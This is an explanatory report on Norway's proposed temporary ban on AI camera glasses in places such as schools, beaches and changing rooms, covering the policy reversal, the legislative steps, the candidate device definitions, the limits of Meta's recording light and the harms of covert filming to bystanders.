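# Norway's proposed temporary ban on AI glasses in public places

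## What Norway's government has proposed

On 5 October 2026, Norway's government said it would ask parliament, the Storting, for a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places. AI glasses, or smart glasses, look like ordinary spectacles but have a camera, a microphone and a voice-controlled AI assistant in the frame. The Norwegian debate centres on glasses that the American technology company Meta develops with the eyewear brands Ray-Ban and Oakley, and which ordinary opticians in Norway sell.

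Torgeir Micaelsen, who announced the proposed ban, had then been minister of digitalisation and public governance for four weeks. He was worried that powerful new technology could photograph, film or record bystanders without their knowledge. According to the Norwegian news agency NTB, in Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026), he called the work a high priority and promised the Storting a bill as quickly as the government could produce one. He also promised an expert group to advise on permanent national rules, which is why the ban is temporary. In the Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026), Micaelsen added that a temporary ban would leave time for an "informed debate".

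The government has not settled many details of the ban. It has said only that the ban could cover places such as schools, playgrounds, beaches, shopping centres and gyms with changing rooms. It has yet to decide which devices to include, and whether to cover body-worn cameras and microphones that are not glasses. It wants exemptions for vulnerable groups and for socially useful purposes, but has not specified either. Accounts of the announcement mention no penalty, enforcement authority or end date.

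### A ban on use in some places

The Associated Press reported that the government had ruled out a total ban on AI glasses, and that people should still be able to use such devices privately and in some other places. Fortune ran the story under the headline *Norway floats temporary but total ban on AI glasses as it investigates* (2026), which contradicts the article by calling the ban total. ABC News ran the same text under a headline that referred only to a temporary ban.

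Private use would remain legal, Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places* (2026), as would use where nobody else risks being filmed without consent. "Private use" makes sense only if it refers to private settings such as the wearer's home. Exempting all use for private purposes would leave the ban applying to almost nobody, since most people who wear the glasses to a beach or a museum do so for their own amusement. The bill will have to define the exemption more precisely than the announcement did.

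The government's proposal would limit where people may use AI glasses but leave them legal to sell and own, although others had asked for a stop to sales. A customer could still buy the glasses from an optician in Oslo, wear them home and use them there. Taking them to a swimming pool could be an offence, or at least a breach of the rules, depending on what sanctions the bill contains.

### From refusal to ban in three months

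The same Labour government had rejected a ban in July. The public debate intensified on 30 June, when Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left Party (SV), demanded one in the newspaper Klassekampen. She objected that these were perfectly ordinary glasses that people could use in rather unusual ways, and she feared mass surveillance in situations where nobody wants to be on camera. Digi.no's *SV vil forby Meta-briller* relayed the interview and also reported that Karianne Tung, Micaelsen's predecessor as digitalisation minister, had told the Storting in a written answer that existing law already gave enough protection against unlawful surveillance.

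Within days the Consumer Council, Norway's publicly funded consumer advocate, joined in. Its director for digital policy, Finn Myrstad, wanted the authorities to study as soon as possible whether to ban both the glasses and commercial facial recognition, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbrukerrådet*.

Tung ruled out a ban while she is minister in an interview with Klassekampen, *Tung sier nei til brilleforbud* (Nag, 2026). "We cannot ban everything we don't like," she told the newspaper, as quoted in ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026). According to the interview's photo caption, she was seeing Meta's glasses for the first time. A day later, SV argued that patients could lose trust in health workers who wear AI glasses. The health minister, Jan Christian Vestre, likewise replied that he saw no reason for special rules in the health service (Gøystdal, 2026, *Vestre*).

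In late July Line Coll, director of the Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet), which supervises the use of personal data in Norway, called for a rapid study and suggested that the Storting consider halting sales in the meantime, if Norway had the legal authority to do so. Coll accepted the government's premise that current law applies to the glasses, but said in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet* that it was a little passive to stop there, because legislators can also forbid things when they find the existing rules too weak. Her agency had not examined whether a ban would be compatible with the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, which binds Norway to most of the EU's single-market rules.

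SV meanwhile began work on its own proposal. Mirell Høyer-Berntsen, an SV member of the Storting, complained in August that the government seemed to have no plan except to wait for the EU, which she called a very risky experiment. According to Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller*, the party's draft would ban the glasses, with some exceptions for those that qualify as assistive devices.

On 25 August, Tung's ministry announced in the press release Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* (2026) that she now wanted stricter rules, and it urged employers to consider guidelines for their own premises. Tung said new technology was putting pressure on people's private lives. CTV News' *Norway to crack down on use of smart glasses* quoted her example of a possible rule, a ban on "features such as facial recognition of other people in public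 spaces". Such a rule would prohibit a feature without banning the glasses themselves, and it would not restrict plain filming, which had been Bergstø's main complaint.

Under Tung's plan, an expert group would first look at the options and suggest rules for glasses and other everyday objects with built-in cameras. The government would then study the suggestions and send any proposals out for consultation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller*. The Storting would have nothing to vote on until after that.

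The plan lasted about two weeks. At the end of August the education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their own rules, and several did, while Tung, a fellow Labour minister, resisted a national ban. Tung left the government in early September. The following week Micaelsen told the public broadcaster NRK that he was considering a ban, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller* noted that he had reached the opposite conclusion from his predecessor. He was open to exempting blind people, among others, and still intended the expert group to assess whether a ban was a good idea. By 5 October the government had decided on the ban, and the group's task was to consider the permanent rules instead.

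The two ministers seem to have largely agreed on the problem. In August, Tung wanted to prevent people from using such equipment to monitor others in public, and Micaelsen gave nearly the same reason in October. But Tung would have studied the issue before legislating, whereas Micaelsen wants a provisional law while the study goes on. It is hard to find new evidence from between those dates that would explain the change. However, the minister was new, and there was considerable pressure to act. Municipalities and some large employers had already done so. The bank DNB made its own rules because it thought the law had a gap and feared that the glasses could pick up customer information or confidential conversations.

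### Who would have to vote for it

Labour governs alone and won 53 of the Storting's 169 seats in the September 2025 election. A majority is 85 votes when every member takes part, so Labour needs some opposition parties to support the bill, and they can ask for changes in return.

SV wants to go further than the government. It first demanded a general ban, and by October it was also calling for a halt to sales until regulation is in place. Both measures would affect even people who would never take the glasses near a school or a changing room. SV accepts exceptions for people with particular needs, which is close to what Micaelsen has promised.

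The Centre Party (Sp) asked for a narrower ban, on all use of the glasses around children, to take effect immediately. Its justice spokesman, Bent-Joacim Bentzen, asked the new minister, Micaelsen, whether he would have allowed someone to livestream his own child's nappy change from a kindergarten. If not, Bentzen said in Digi.no's *Senterpartiet vil innføre nasjonalt forbud mot KI-briller rundt barn* (2026), the glasses had to go at once. He cited the town of Fredrikstad as a model, which had just introduced a temporary ban for everyone who works with children and young people, pending a final decision. Micaelsen's answer at the time was the expert group. Three weeks later he announced essentially the approach Bentzen had suggested, a temporary ban followed by a final decision, but extended it to many places used by adults as well as children.

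On paper, the government has allies in SV and Sp, but each won only nine seats in 2025. With Labour's 53, that makes 71, which is 14 short of a majority, so the bill needs at least one more sizeable party or two small ones. Support for some kind of ban does extend beyond SV and Sp. Kommunal Rapport's *Utdanningsforbundet vil ha raskt forbud mot KI-briller* (2026) reports that the Union of Education Norway and a number of parties in the Storting wanted one in schools and kindergartens as soon as possible. The same parties may not vote for a ban in parks and shopping centres, where the case is harder to make and more wearers would be affected. The provisions on children could plausibly pass easily, leaving the Storting to argue about the rest.

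### From announcement to law

A minister's announcement has no legal force in Norway. A new ban of this kind requires a statute, and the bill must still go through several stages.

The ministry first writes a draft, which has to settle the questions the October announcement left open. Anyone who faces a sanction must be able to tell from the law which devices, places and acts it covers. Because the law is temporary, the draft must also say whether it ends on a fixed date or when permanent rules replace it.

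The next step is public consultation, in which the ministry publishes the draft with its reasoning and invites comments from authorities, companies, organisations and the public. Under the government's instructions for preparing laws, the deadline for comments is normally three months and should not be shorter than six weeks. A ministry may skip the consultation in limited circumstances, such as when it is not practicable, but that would be hard to justify for a measure that affects blind users, retailers, museums and every school in the country.

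EEA states must also notify the European authorities and each other of draft technical rules for products and online services, then wait before adopting them. Norway's other big technology bill of 2026, an age limit for social media, is subject to this process. In the Norwegian Government's *Norwegian Social Media age restrictions Law on Track to Be Introduced* (2026), ministers said on 24 April that they would put the bill to the Storting before the end of the year. The European Commission's *Návrh zákona o zavedení věkové hranice pro používání sociálních médií* (2026), the Czech version of the notification record, gives 8 May as the date of receipt and 11 August as the end of the waiting period. The law firm CMS expected the age limit to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. A rule on where people may wear AI glasses may not need to be notified, depending partly on how it is drafted. A rule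 that only governs conduct at a swimming pool is less likely to need notification than one that affects how companies design or market the product.

After consultation, the ministry revises the text into a formal bill, which the government approves in the Council of State, its meeting with the King. Approval can come on the same day the ministry recommends the bill, as it did on 13 March 2026 for the Ministry of Justice's *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv* (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet, 2026).

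The Storting then sends the bill to one of its standing committees. The committee examines it, often hears outside witnesses, and writes a recommendation in which each party can state its view and propose amendments. A minority government does much of its bargaining at this stage. The full chamber then considers the committee's recommendation rather than the government's original text. For example, the second item on the agenda for 23 November 2023 in Stortinget's *Stortingstidende* (2023) is the health committee's recommendation on changes to the tobacco law. The chamber votes on a law twice, at least three days apart. If both votes succeed, the King gives formal assent, and the law takes effect on a date set in the law or later chosen by the government.

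SV would instead go through a members' proposal, which any member of the Storting can put forward. These proposals can contain statutory text, but many only instruct the government to act. For example, *Representantforslag 236 S* (Røse and Lossius, 2026) proposed in March 2026 that the Storting ask the government to bring forward a minimum age of 13 for buying a smartphone. If the Storting had agreed, a ministry would have had to start drafting, but shops would not have had to change anything right away. An SV proposal on AI glasses in the same form would put pressure on Micaelsen but would not replace his bill.

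### Where the bill and the expert group stand

As of 5 December 2026, the ban is at the first of these stages. The government has announced it and is working on the bill. No consultation paper appears to have been published, and the government has not submitted a bill to the Storting. National law therefore restricts AI glasses no more than it did before the announcement, and the only existing bans are those set by municipalities, schools and employers.

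According to the most recent timetable, reported by NTB on 23 November in Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026), the government aims to put a draft law before the Storting during spring 2027. That is much later than "as soon as possible" may have suggested in October, though it is not slow for Norwegian legislation. With a normal three-month consultation and a few weeks to consider the replies, the consultation paper would have to come out around the turn of the year for a bill to be ready in April. With the six-week minimum, it could wait until February. The Storting's working year usually ends in June, so a bill that arrives late in the spring could easily slip to the autumn, a full year after the announcement.

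In November, NTB also described the coming measure more broadly than it had in October, as a ban on AI glasses "and body-worn technology". The government had earlier said only that it would examine whether to include other devices. Without a published draft, NTB's wording is weak evidence that the government has decided to include them, and it may just be a reporter's shorthand.

Tung promised the expert group on 25 August, Micaelsen promised it again in September, and on 5 October NTB learned that work on setting it up had begun. No list of members, mandate or deadline appears to have been published yet. The ministry did create a fast-working expert group on 13 November, but its job is to assess what AI means for Norway's fundamental security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026).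 If the group on AI glasses starts late, the permanent rules will be delayed, and the temporary ban, which is meant to last until the experts have finished, will have to last longer.

There has been no visible sign of SV's own proposal in the Storting since August. The party may still submit it, or may wait and amend the government's bill in committee, where its votes have more influence.

Meta has begun to argue for exceptions. Its product chief for wearable devices met Norwegian journalists on 19 November and was "not particularly enthusiastic" about the plan, according to the headline of *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud* (Resvoll, 2026). He hoped the government would take account of users who get great value from the glasses. The text of the ban has not yet been written, so the ministry can still consider his request.

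## Which devices would count as AI glasses

The Associated Press report on ABC News presented the temporary ban as a way to gain time to choose which types of device to regulate. The permanent rules can wait for that choice, but people can obey the temporary ban only if it defines the devices from its first day. Everyday names vary, and Resvoll noted that Norwegians also call the products smart glasses, Meta glasses and *pervobriller*, or "perv glasses". Any workable definition has to cover at least the Ray-Ban Meta line.

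### How Ray-Ban Meta glasses work

Ray-Ban Meta glasses look much like ordinary Ray-Bans. According to Tom's Guide's *Smart glasses vs. regular glasses*, the main differences are a thicker frame, which holds the battery and electronics, and a small dark camera lens in one upper corner. The wearer connects the glasses to a phone running the Meta AI app.

The wearer of Meta's glasses presses a button on the frame to take a photo, or holds it down to start a video and presses again to stop. The wearer can also say "Hey Meta, take a photo" or "Hey Meta, take a video". An attentive bystander might see a hand go up to the frame or hear the command. Meta Ray-Ban Display, a model with a built-in screen, can give fewer clues. Its wearer can also control the camera with a hand gesture that a wristband detects, according to Meta's *How to capture photos and videos with AI glasses*.

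The glasses store photos and videos at first. To view or share them, the wearer imports them through the app, which saves them in the phone's ordinary photo library and removes them from the glasses. The app keeps a temporary copy during the transfer and deletes it shortly afterwards, according to Meta's *How media storage works with AI glasses*. Some functions, such as telling the glasses to send a photo to someone, may also pass the picture through Meta's servers. Meta's *Learn more about cloud media on AI glasses* says that the company deletes those copies after 30 days and that wearers can turn cloud processing off.

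When the wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, such as a parking sign in a foreign language, the glasses take a photo and send it to Meta's servers, where an AI model analyses it and returns an answer within moments. In an explanation quoted in Dark Reading's *Meta's AI-Powered Ray-Bans Portend Privacy Issues*, Meta said it stored every photo processed this way and would use them to train its AI. Photos in the phone's gallery are not used for training unless the wearer shares them with the assistant, according to a customer FAQ from the retailer Sunglass Hut.

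Meta also stores what people say to the assistant. MacRumors (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped letting wearers opt out of this storage, though they could still delete recordings afterwards. *AI GLASSES LEGAL*, a newer notice from Meta, says that wearers can manage the storage in their settings. The microphone may pick up people nearby too. The glasses also constantly generate usage data, which Meta can keep on the glasses, the phone or its own servers.

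Livestreaming has featured heavily in the Norwegian debate, but Meta's product page lists it only for the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta. If that is still correct, the livestreamed nappy change that Bentzen described to the minister would require that model. Someone wearing a newer pair could still film the scene and upload it a few minutes later.

### What the recording light shows

A white light on the front of the frame is meant to show bystanders that the wearer is taking photos or video. It blinks briefly for a photo. Meta (2026) says in a set of answers to common questions that the light keeps blinking throughout a video, but the company's help page describes it as staying on. The wearer cannot switch it off. The glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer can hear it, and Meta considers a louder one impractical.

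The light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses is 2 millimetres across, up from 0.9 on their predecessor, the 2021 Ray-Ban Stories. Meta says its tests showed that people can see the light in daytime. Critics doubt that the light is enough. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some people cannot see it well in daylight or do not recognise what it means.

The light also does not show every use of the camera. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the company leaves the light off when the camera only supplies images to AI features, because people would stop noticing a light that blinked too often and because bystanders care most about pictures that the wearer keeps or shares. The first reason is sensible, since people do learn to ignore constant warnings. The second is weaker, because a photo that the wearer never keeps may still end up on Meta's servers. Meta says it protects bystanders in these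 cases by steps such as removing key identifying information, but someone standing in front of the glasses cannot check this.

The 2023 Ray-Ban Meta's hardware turns the indicator light on whenever the camera is in use, so the camera should be idle when the light is off. On a newer pair, the assistant could be using the camera even with the light off, and few bystanders could tell the two models apart.

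Some wearers have found ways to defeat the light, and Meta has responded with updates. Starting with the 2023 model, the camera would not start if the light was covered. In July 2026 the company added a check for modified or destroyed lights (The Star, *Meta updates Ray-Ban smart glasses to prevent hidden recording*, 2026). On 27 August it began releasing another update, which stops a recording as soon as the light is covered. Until then the glasses had checked the light only when a recording began (Schenck, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*, 2026). The update covers the Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta-branded glasses (Thairath Online, *Norway Plans to Tighten Controls on Smart Glasses with Cameras*, 2026) and was the second privacy update in less than two months (Bell, *Meta is closing a loophole that allowed people to record*, 2026). Alex Himmel, the Meta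 executive who later met Norwegian journalists, acknowledged that the company would probably need to release more.

The August update also showed that Meta had overstated the protection. In 2025 the company wrote that covering the light during a recording would disable the camera, and in July 2026 it wrote that nobody could take photos or videos until the light was clear again. Neither statement was true of a video already being recorded. A law that accepted a recording light as a safeguard would therefore rely on software that the manufacturer writes and can change.

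### How many people have them

EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes the glasses with Meta, sold about 2 million pairs in 2023 and 2024 combined and more than 7 million in 2025. Forecasts put 2026 sales at 20 million. These worldwide figures come from the American broadcaster CNBC, as cited by NTB in Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet ber kjedene stanse salget av KI-briller* (2026).

Nobody has published a figure for how many AI glasses have been sold in Norway. The optician chains Synsam, Brilleland and Interoptik sell them there, while Specsavers told NTB that it does not stock smart glasses. EssilorLuxottica owns both Brilleland and Interoptik, so it presumably knows roughly how many those two chains have sold, and the ministry could ask it. Without a number, the ministry cannot say whether the ban would affect a few thousand people or many times that, or how many of them bought the glasses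 with prescription lenses.

### The three definitions

The government is weighing three definitions, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune:

- glasses with a camera and audio recording
- glasses with a camera and AI functions
- other body-worn technology as well, if it has a camera, audio recording "and/or AI"

Micaelsen is concerned about people being recorded without their knowledge, so a good definition would cover all devices that can photograph, film or record people unnoticed, and no others. The table applies the three definitions literally to seven devices.

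| Device | Glasses with camera and audio recording | Glasses with camera and AI | Body-worn technology with camera, audio or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Display glasses without a camera | Left out, even if they record sound | Left out, even if they record sound | Covered if they record sound or use AI, even if they only show text |
| Camera glasses without AI | Covered, but only if they record sound | Wrongly left out | Covered |
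| Earbuds with cameras | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out | Covered |
| AI pendant that records conversations | Wrongly left out | Wrongly left out | Covered |
| Action camera on a chest strap | Left out | Left out | Covered, although people can see it |
| Hearing aid that processes speech with AI | Rightly left out | Rightly left out | Wrongly covered |

The biggest weakness of the camera-and-AI definition is that it leaves out camera glasses without AI. These are the simplest kind of hidden camera, and the person being filmed is no better off because the glasses lack an assistant. Meta's Ray-Ban Stories could photograph and film people before the company added an assistant that interprets images. Under this definition, the ban would not cover filming in a changing room with an older or cheaper pair without AI, even though it would forbid the same act with a newer pair that has it.

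It is also hard to say when glasses have AI. The model that answers questions about a photo from Ray-Ban Meta glasses, the best-known AI glasses, runs on Meta's servers. If the law required the AI to be inside the frame, it might not cover these glasses. If the law also counted AI that the wearer reaches through a phone, almost any connected camera would qualify, because its owner can send the pictures to an AI assistant later. A wearer who turned off "Hey Meta" could also argue that the glasses no longer had AI functions, though their camera would work as before.

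Whether glasses have AI is a poor test of whether they can film people secretly. The case for including AI in the definition is that it can turn a picture of a stranger into information about them, most worryingly through facial recognition. Teknisk Ukeblad reported that in September Micaelsen told NRK he was very worried about body-worn technology "in combination with" AI. But a rule against particular functions, like the one Tung suggested in August, could deal with identification directly.

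The camera-and-audio definition avoids this problem by leaving out AI. It covers Ray-Ban Meta glasses whatever their settings, as well as simpler camera glasses that record sound. But glasses that film without sound would not be covered, even though silent video from a swimming pool is hardly less intrusive. A manufacturer could also avoid the law by removing sound recording from a model. If a future pair had a camera that only served the assistant and never saved anything for the wearer, a court would have to decide whether that pair records at all. The ministry could fix most of these problems by covering all glasses with a camera.

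The two definitions limited to glasses exclude devices worn elsewhere on the body. Tung warned in August that companies were building AI, cameras and microphones into earbuds and caps as well as glasses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. Only the body-worn definition covers a pendant that records conversations, which may be harder to notice than glasses because it has no lens and can hang under a jumper.

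Read literally, however, the body-worn definition would also cover many common devices that nobody has complained about. Smartwatches can make voice recordings, and some fitness bands use AI to interpret the wearer's pulse. Wireless earbuds have microphones that send sound to a phone, which can record it.

Hearing aids are the clearest example of a device that the definition could include by mistake. Some modern hearing aids use AI to separate speech from background noise, so they process other people's voices all day. They do this to help the wearer hear, and they normally keep no recording. SV's proposed exception for assistive devices would probably cover them, but it would be better to leave them out of the definition so that a hard-of-hearing person at a museum did not have to rely on an exemption to wear one.

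Display glasses without a camera raise a similar problem. Smart glasses can project text and maps into the wearer's view, according to CTV News, and this doesn't require filming anyone. There is little reason to ban a pair from a park if it can't record, but a pair that records and transcribes conversations belongs in the same group as the pendant.

The action camera is more debatable. A camera on a chest strap is in plain view and most people know what it is, so it is much less likely to film them without their knowledge, though they may not know whether it is running. Meta argues that its glasses have a recording light whereas phones and action cameras do not, and it has a point about consistency. A parent at a playground could reasonably ask why a visible camera that is filming is legal while glasses that are not recording are banned. The best answer is that people can recognise the camera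 and then move away or object. If disguise justifies the ban, the law could be limited to cameras and microphones in objects that people would not normally take for recording equipment.

The ministry could improve the body-worn definition by dropping "AI" and covering only devices that can store or send images or sound of other people. This would exclude most hearing aids, fitness bands and simple display glasses, but still cover the pendant and the camera earbuds. Because it includes sound, it would also cover ordinary earbuds and watches, which a large share of the population wears every day. Restricting the definition to cameras would avoid this, but would leave out secret audio recording, which Micaelsen specifically mentioned.

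Whether the ban should cover microphones as well as cameras may depend on the place. The main worry in a changing room or at a beach is pictures, but in a doctor's office it may well be sound. The law could ban body-worn cameras in all the selected places and add microphones only where people discuss private matters, though wearers would then have more to remember.

For a temporary law, a narrow definition that covers all glasses with a camera, with or without AI or sound, looks better. Staff and wearers could understand it, and it would cover the products that started the debate. Reuters reported that the expert group will advise on permanent rules for body-worn technology in general, so rules for pendants and earbuds could wait for its advice. However, those devices could become common before the permanent rules are in place.

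### Prescription glasses

Many people cannot put their glasses away as they would a phone, because they need them to see. According to Meta, all Ray-Ban Meta glasses and one of the Oakley models take prescription lenses. Some buyers will have no other pair with their current prescription. If the law forbade them to wear the glasses in a shopping centre, they would have to carry a second pair, stay away or walk around without seeing properly.

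Many people who wear glasses own an older pair, and the ministry could reasonably expect them to use it at a swimming pool. This is harder to expect of people whose prescription is strong or has recently changed, because new lenses may be expensive. These customers also bought a legal product from an optician, in some cases before anyone had proposed a ban. A transition period would give them time to buy ordinary glasses. Opticians could warn buyers now, or sell an ordinary pair at a discount with each pair of AI glasses.

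Exempting everyone with prescription lenses would solve the problem for those wearers but badly weaken the ban. A guard would need a close look to tell whether a lens has a prescription, and people could easily get around the rule with very weak prescription lenses. Short-sighted people need only the lenses, unlike blind and partially sighted people, who may need the camera and the assistant. The law could therefore let short-sighted people keep their glasses on as long as the camera does not work.

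### Wearing a switched-off pair

Whether that is possible depends on what the law means by "use". It could mean wearing the glasses at all, wearing them while they are on, or only filming with them or asking the assistant about something in view.

If the ban covered only filming and asking the assistant questions that use the camera, people who need prescription lenses could keep wearing their AI glasses. But the ban would be very hard to enforce, because staff would have to rely on an indicator light that is easy to miss and can stay off when the assistant uses the camera. It would also do little to reassure bystanders, who would still see the glasses and wonder whether the camera was on.

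A ban on wearing glasses that are switched on fits better with the government's promise to allow use where nobody risks being filmed without consent, since glasses that are off pose no such risk. Meta's product page suggests turning the glasses off to ensure complete privacy. However, glasses that are off look the same as glasses that are on but not recording. A lifeguard would have to trust the wearer or ask to inspect the glasses, and the wearer could switch them on again soon afterwards.

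A ban on wearing AI glasses at all would be the easiest to enforce. Staff would only need to recognise the glasses, though that takes a close look, and they would sometimes stop people wearing ordinary thick-framed Ray-Bans. The law would also punish people who wore AI glasses without recording anyone.

A visible cover over the camera could be a compromise. A swimming pool or museum could hand out stickers, and the law could treat glasses with a covered camera as not in use. Staff could check the sticker from a few metres away, and the wearer could still see through the glasses. The sticker would not stop the microphone, so it would suit a beach or a changing room better than a doctor's office. The ministry would also have to write the rule carefully, because a wearer can peel off a sticker as easily as switch on the glasses, although other people can see when the sticker is missing.

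## The harm: being recorded or identified without knowing it

The choice between these rules depends on which harm the ban should prevent. Micaelsen's stated worry was that wearers could film or record people without their knowledge. Others in the Norwegian debate have raised mass surveillance, livestreams from kindergartens, facial recognition and confidential conversations in a bank. Knowing about the glasses would protect a bystander from some of these harms much better than from others.

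### Seen, recorded, published, identified

A woman who sunbathes on a public beach lets other people see her, which does her little harm. She knows roughly who is looking, because anyone who can see her is usually close enough for her to see them. If a stranger stares, she can move or put on a shirt. In an article on the law of covert filming, Basu (2026) writes, "Public life has always involved being seen." AI glasses don't change whether the wearer can see her, since he could have seen her through any pair.

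Recording a woman on a beach takes more from her than watching her does, because the wearer of the glasses can replay the video, enlarge it and show it to people who weren't there. She may not find out, and perhaps nobody will ever watch it, in which case it is debatable how much she has lost. Most people would still say that a film from a changing room wrongs the person in it, but few would say the same of someone who walks through the background of a holiday video. Either way, she now depends on what a stranger decides to do with the file. Knowing helps her most at the time of recording, when she can still turn away, leave or ask the wearer to stop. If she asks the wearer to delete the video afterwards, the wearer can refuse.

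However, secret recording does not always harm someone who deserves protection. For *The connected gaze*, a study commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, Bruna (2026) interviewed seven users of AI glasses and fifteen non-users between March and August 2026. One theme was filming to secure evidence of other people's conduct. Many people would side with a shop worker who secretly filmed a threatening customer.

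When a recording is published, the person in it can't choose who sees it. The Independent reports that a woman named Zanjani turned down a man and forgot about him until a friend sent her a video of the whole conversation a week later. He had been wearing camera glasses and had posted it on Instagram. If she had known about the camera, she could have refused to talk. Finding out later gives less protection. A woman interviewed in a report by ABC17 News began to suspect the glasses after a similar encounter, found the man's account and asked him not to post her. He had posted the video by the next morning, and it reached almost 20 million views. Another woman, whom Digital Trends calls Alice, asked for a video to be taken down and ended up in a dispute over payment. The man who had posted it said the wording about payment was a misunderstanding to do with editing services.

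Identification takes away the anonymity that most people have among strangers. Someone who learns the sunbather's name may be able to find her home or workplace. Unless she can avoid being photographed, knowing about the glasses helps her least against this harm, because she cannot change her face and anyone with the picture can search for her face within seconds or a year later. 404 Media's *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* describes a case reported by the BBC in which a secretly filmed woman's phone number appeared with the video. Strangers harassed her by phone for weeks, and men came to her workplace and repeated lines from the clip.

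Basu argues that the harm is being made findable and targetable on a large scale. If that is right, a ban on using the glasses in certain places is an indirect remedy, because it prevents the later harms only by preventing the recording. It does act early enough to matter, because nobody can reliably withdraw a video once millions of people have seen it. But it also forbids many recordings that nobody would publish or search.

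### The comparison with phones

Almost everyone at a Norwegian beach already carries a camera, so the case for singling out glasses has to explain what is different about them. Tom Sulston, head of policy at the Australian group Digital Rights Watch, gives the usual explanation in CIVICUS Lens' *PRIVACY RIGHTS* (2026). People can see a phone or an ordinary camera pointing at them, which lets them ask the user to stop, walk away or behave differently. As an argument against the glasses, this has three premises and a conclusion:

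1. A raised phone shows people that someone may be filming them.
2. Glasses can film without that signal.
3. The small recording light does not replace it.
4. Bystanders therefore cannot object or move away in time.

If you hold a phone up to somebody's face, "they're going to know", says Gene Kang, an American lawyer quoted in *People are going to extreme lengths to stop themselves from being filmed* (Hong, 2026). Someone who knows they are being filmed and doesn't object has arguably consented, but consent is much harder to infer when the camera is in inconspicuous glasses.

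Phones have no outward recording light, so people notice filming by the posture of the person doing it. That posture is harder to notice from across a beach or when the filming happens behind someone's back. A person who wants to film in secret can also avoid it. A passenger who seems to be reading messages on the tram can film the person opposite, and a phone propped against a coffee cup attracts little attention. The first premise is therefore true of open filming with a phone but not of phones in general.

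There is much less doubt that glasses can film without the visible signal of someone raising a phone, since this is one of the reasons people buy them. Bruna's interviewees liked being able to capture a concert or a landscape without stopping to take out a phone and frame the picture. One of them, who had forgotten his glasses on a walk at the beach, found his phone a disappointing substitute. He presumably did not want to deceive anybody, but other people on the beach would be more likely to notice a camera if they saw him take out a phone.

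People can be recorded without knowing it even when the person filming means no harm. A father who films his daughter on a climbing frame through his glasses will also record other people's children, and their parents may not realise that he is filming. If he used a phone, they could see him filming and ask him to wait. Incidental recording like this is probably far more common than voyeurism, though nobody seems to have counted either.

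According to 404 Media, Meta maintains that its glasses are no different from any other camera. The company has a point about determined offenders. Anyone who wants to film secretly in a changing room can hide a phone in a half-open bag or buy a miniature camera disguised as a pen or a clothes hook. A ban on AI glasses would not stop that person, who is prepared to break the law anyway.

But the comparison with hidden cameras leaves out how easily wearers can explain the glasses. A man caught with a camera in a clothes hook has no innocent explanation, whereas a man in Ray-Bans can say he needs them to see. He also doesn't have to plan anything, because the camera is already on his face and points wherever he looks. As Basu puts it, "recording can look like eye contact." The glasses have made secret filming easy enough to do on impulse and hard to tell from ordinary behaviour. A ban would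 probably do more to prevent impulsive and thoughtless filming than to stop the people parents fear most.

### Do bystanders notice the light?

Meta's answer to the third premise is the recording light, which *Privacy, built in every pair* calls "a light you can't miss". The company's tests suggested that people can see the light in daytime, but they still may not notice it or understand it.

In an informal test, Brian X. Chen of The New York Times took 200 photos and videos with an early pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, on hiking trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him. Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes his explanation that good manners keep people from staring at or remarking on what a stranger wears. Chen could not tell how many people had seen the light and kept quiet, so his test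 doesn't show how often people notice it. But the light gives people little chance to object to being recorded if they are too polite to look at it.

In the YouTube videos analysed in *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), some users of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses also called the light too subtle in daylight and pointed out that people expect a recording light to be red. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier findings that status lights are often too subtle, and adds that a signal has to be intuitive as well as noticeable. A bystander may well mistake a white blink on a pair of sunglasses for a reflection.

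The best recent figures come from *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 293 people in the role of bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers considered the light sufficient. Around four in ten bystanders thought it too small and easy to overlook. Similar shares said that it becomes invisible in bright surroundings, that it means nothing to people who don't know the product, and that wearers can cover it on purpose. Asked which other signals they would prefer, 71.7% of bystanders chose a sound, and only 6.1% thought the light alone was enough.

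The survey may well make the light seem more effective than it is, because the researchers first showed everyone where it was and explained what it meant. Most people on a beach have had no such explanation. On the other hand, the participants judged pictures and descriptions rather than real glasses. The researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, and more than 80% of the participants had a degree, so the percentages may not apply to Norwegians in general.

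No published experiment appears to have measured how often bystanders notice the light on glasses like Meta's. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that a two-week diary study of wearers recorded their experiences and their accounts of bystanders but did not measure detection. Such an experiment would be cheap. A researcher could wear the glasses past a few hundred people in a shopping centre, filming as they passed half of them, and an assistant could then ask people what they had seen. The Norwegian expert group could commission one before it decides whether requiring a better light would be an adequate permanent rule. The experiment should also be run on a beach in July, to test the light in bright sun.

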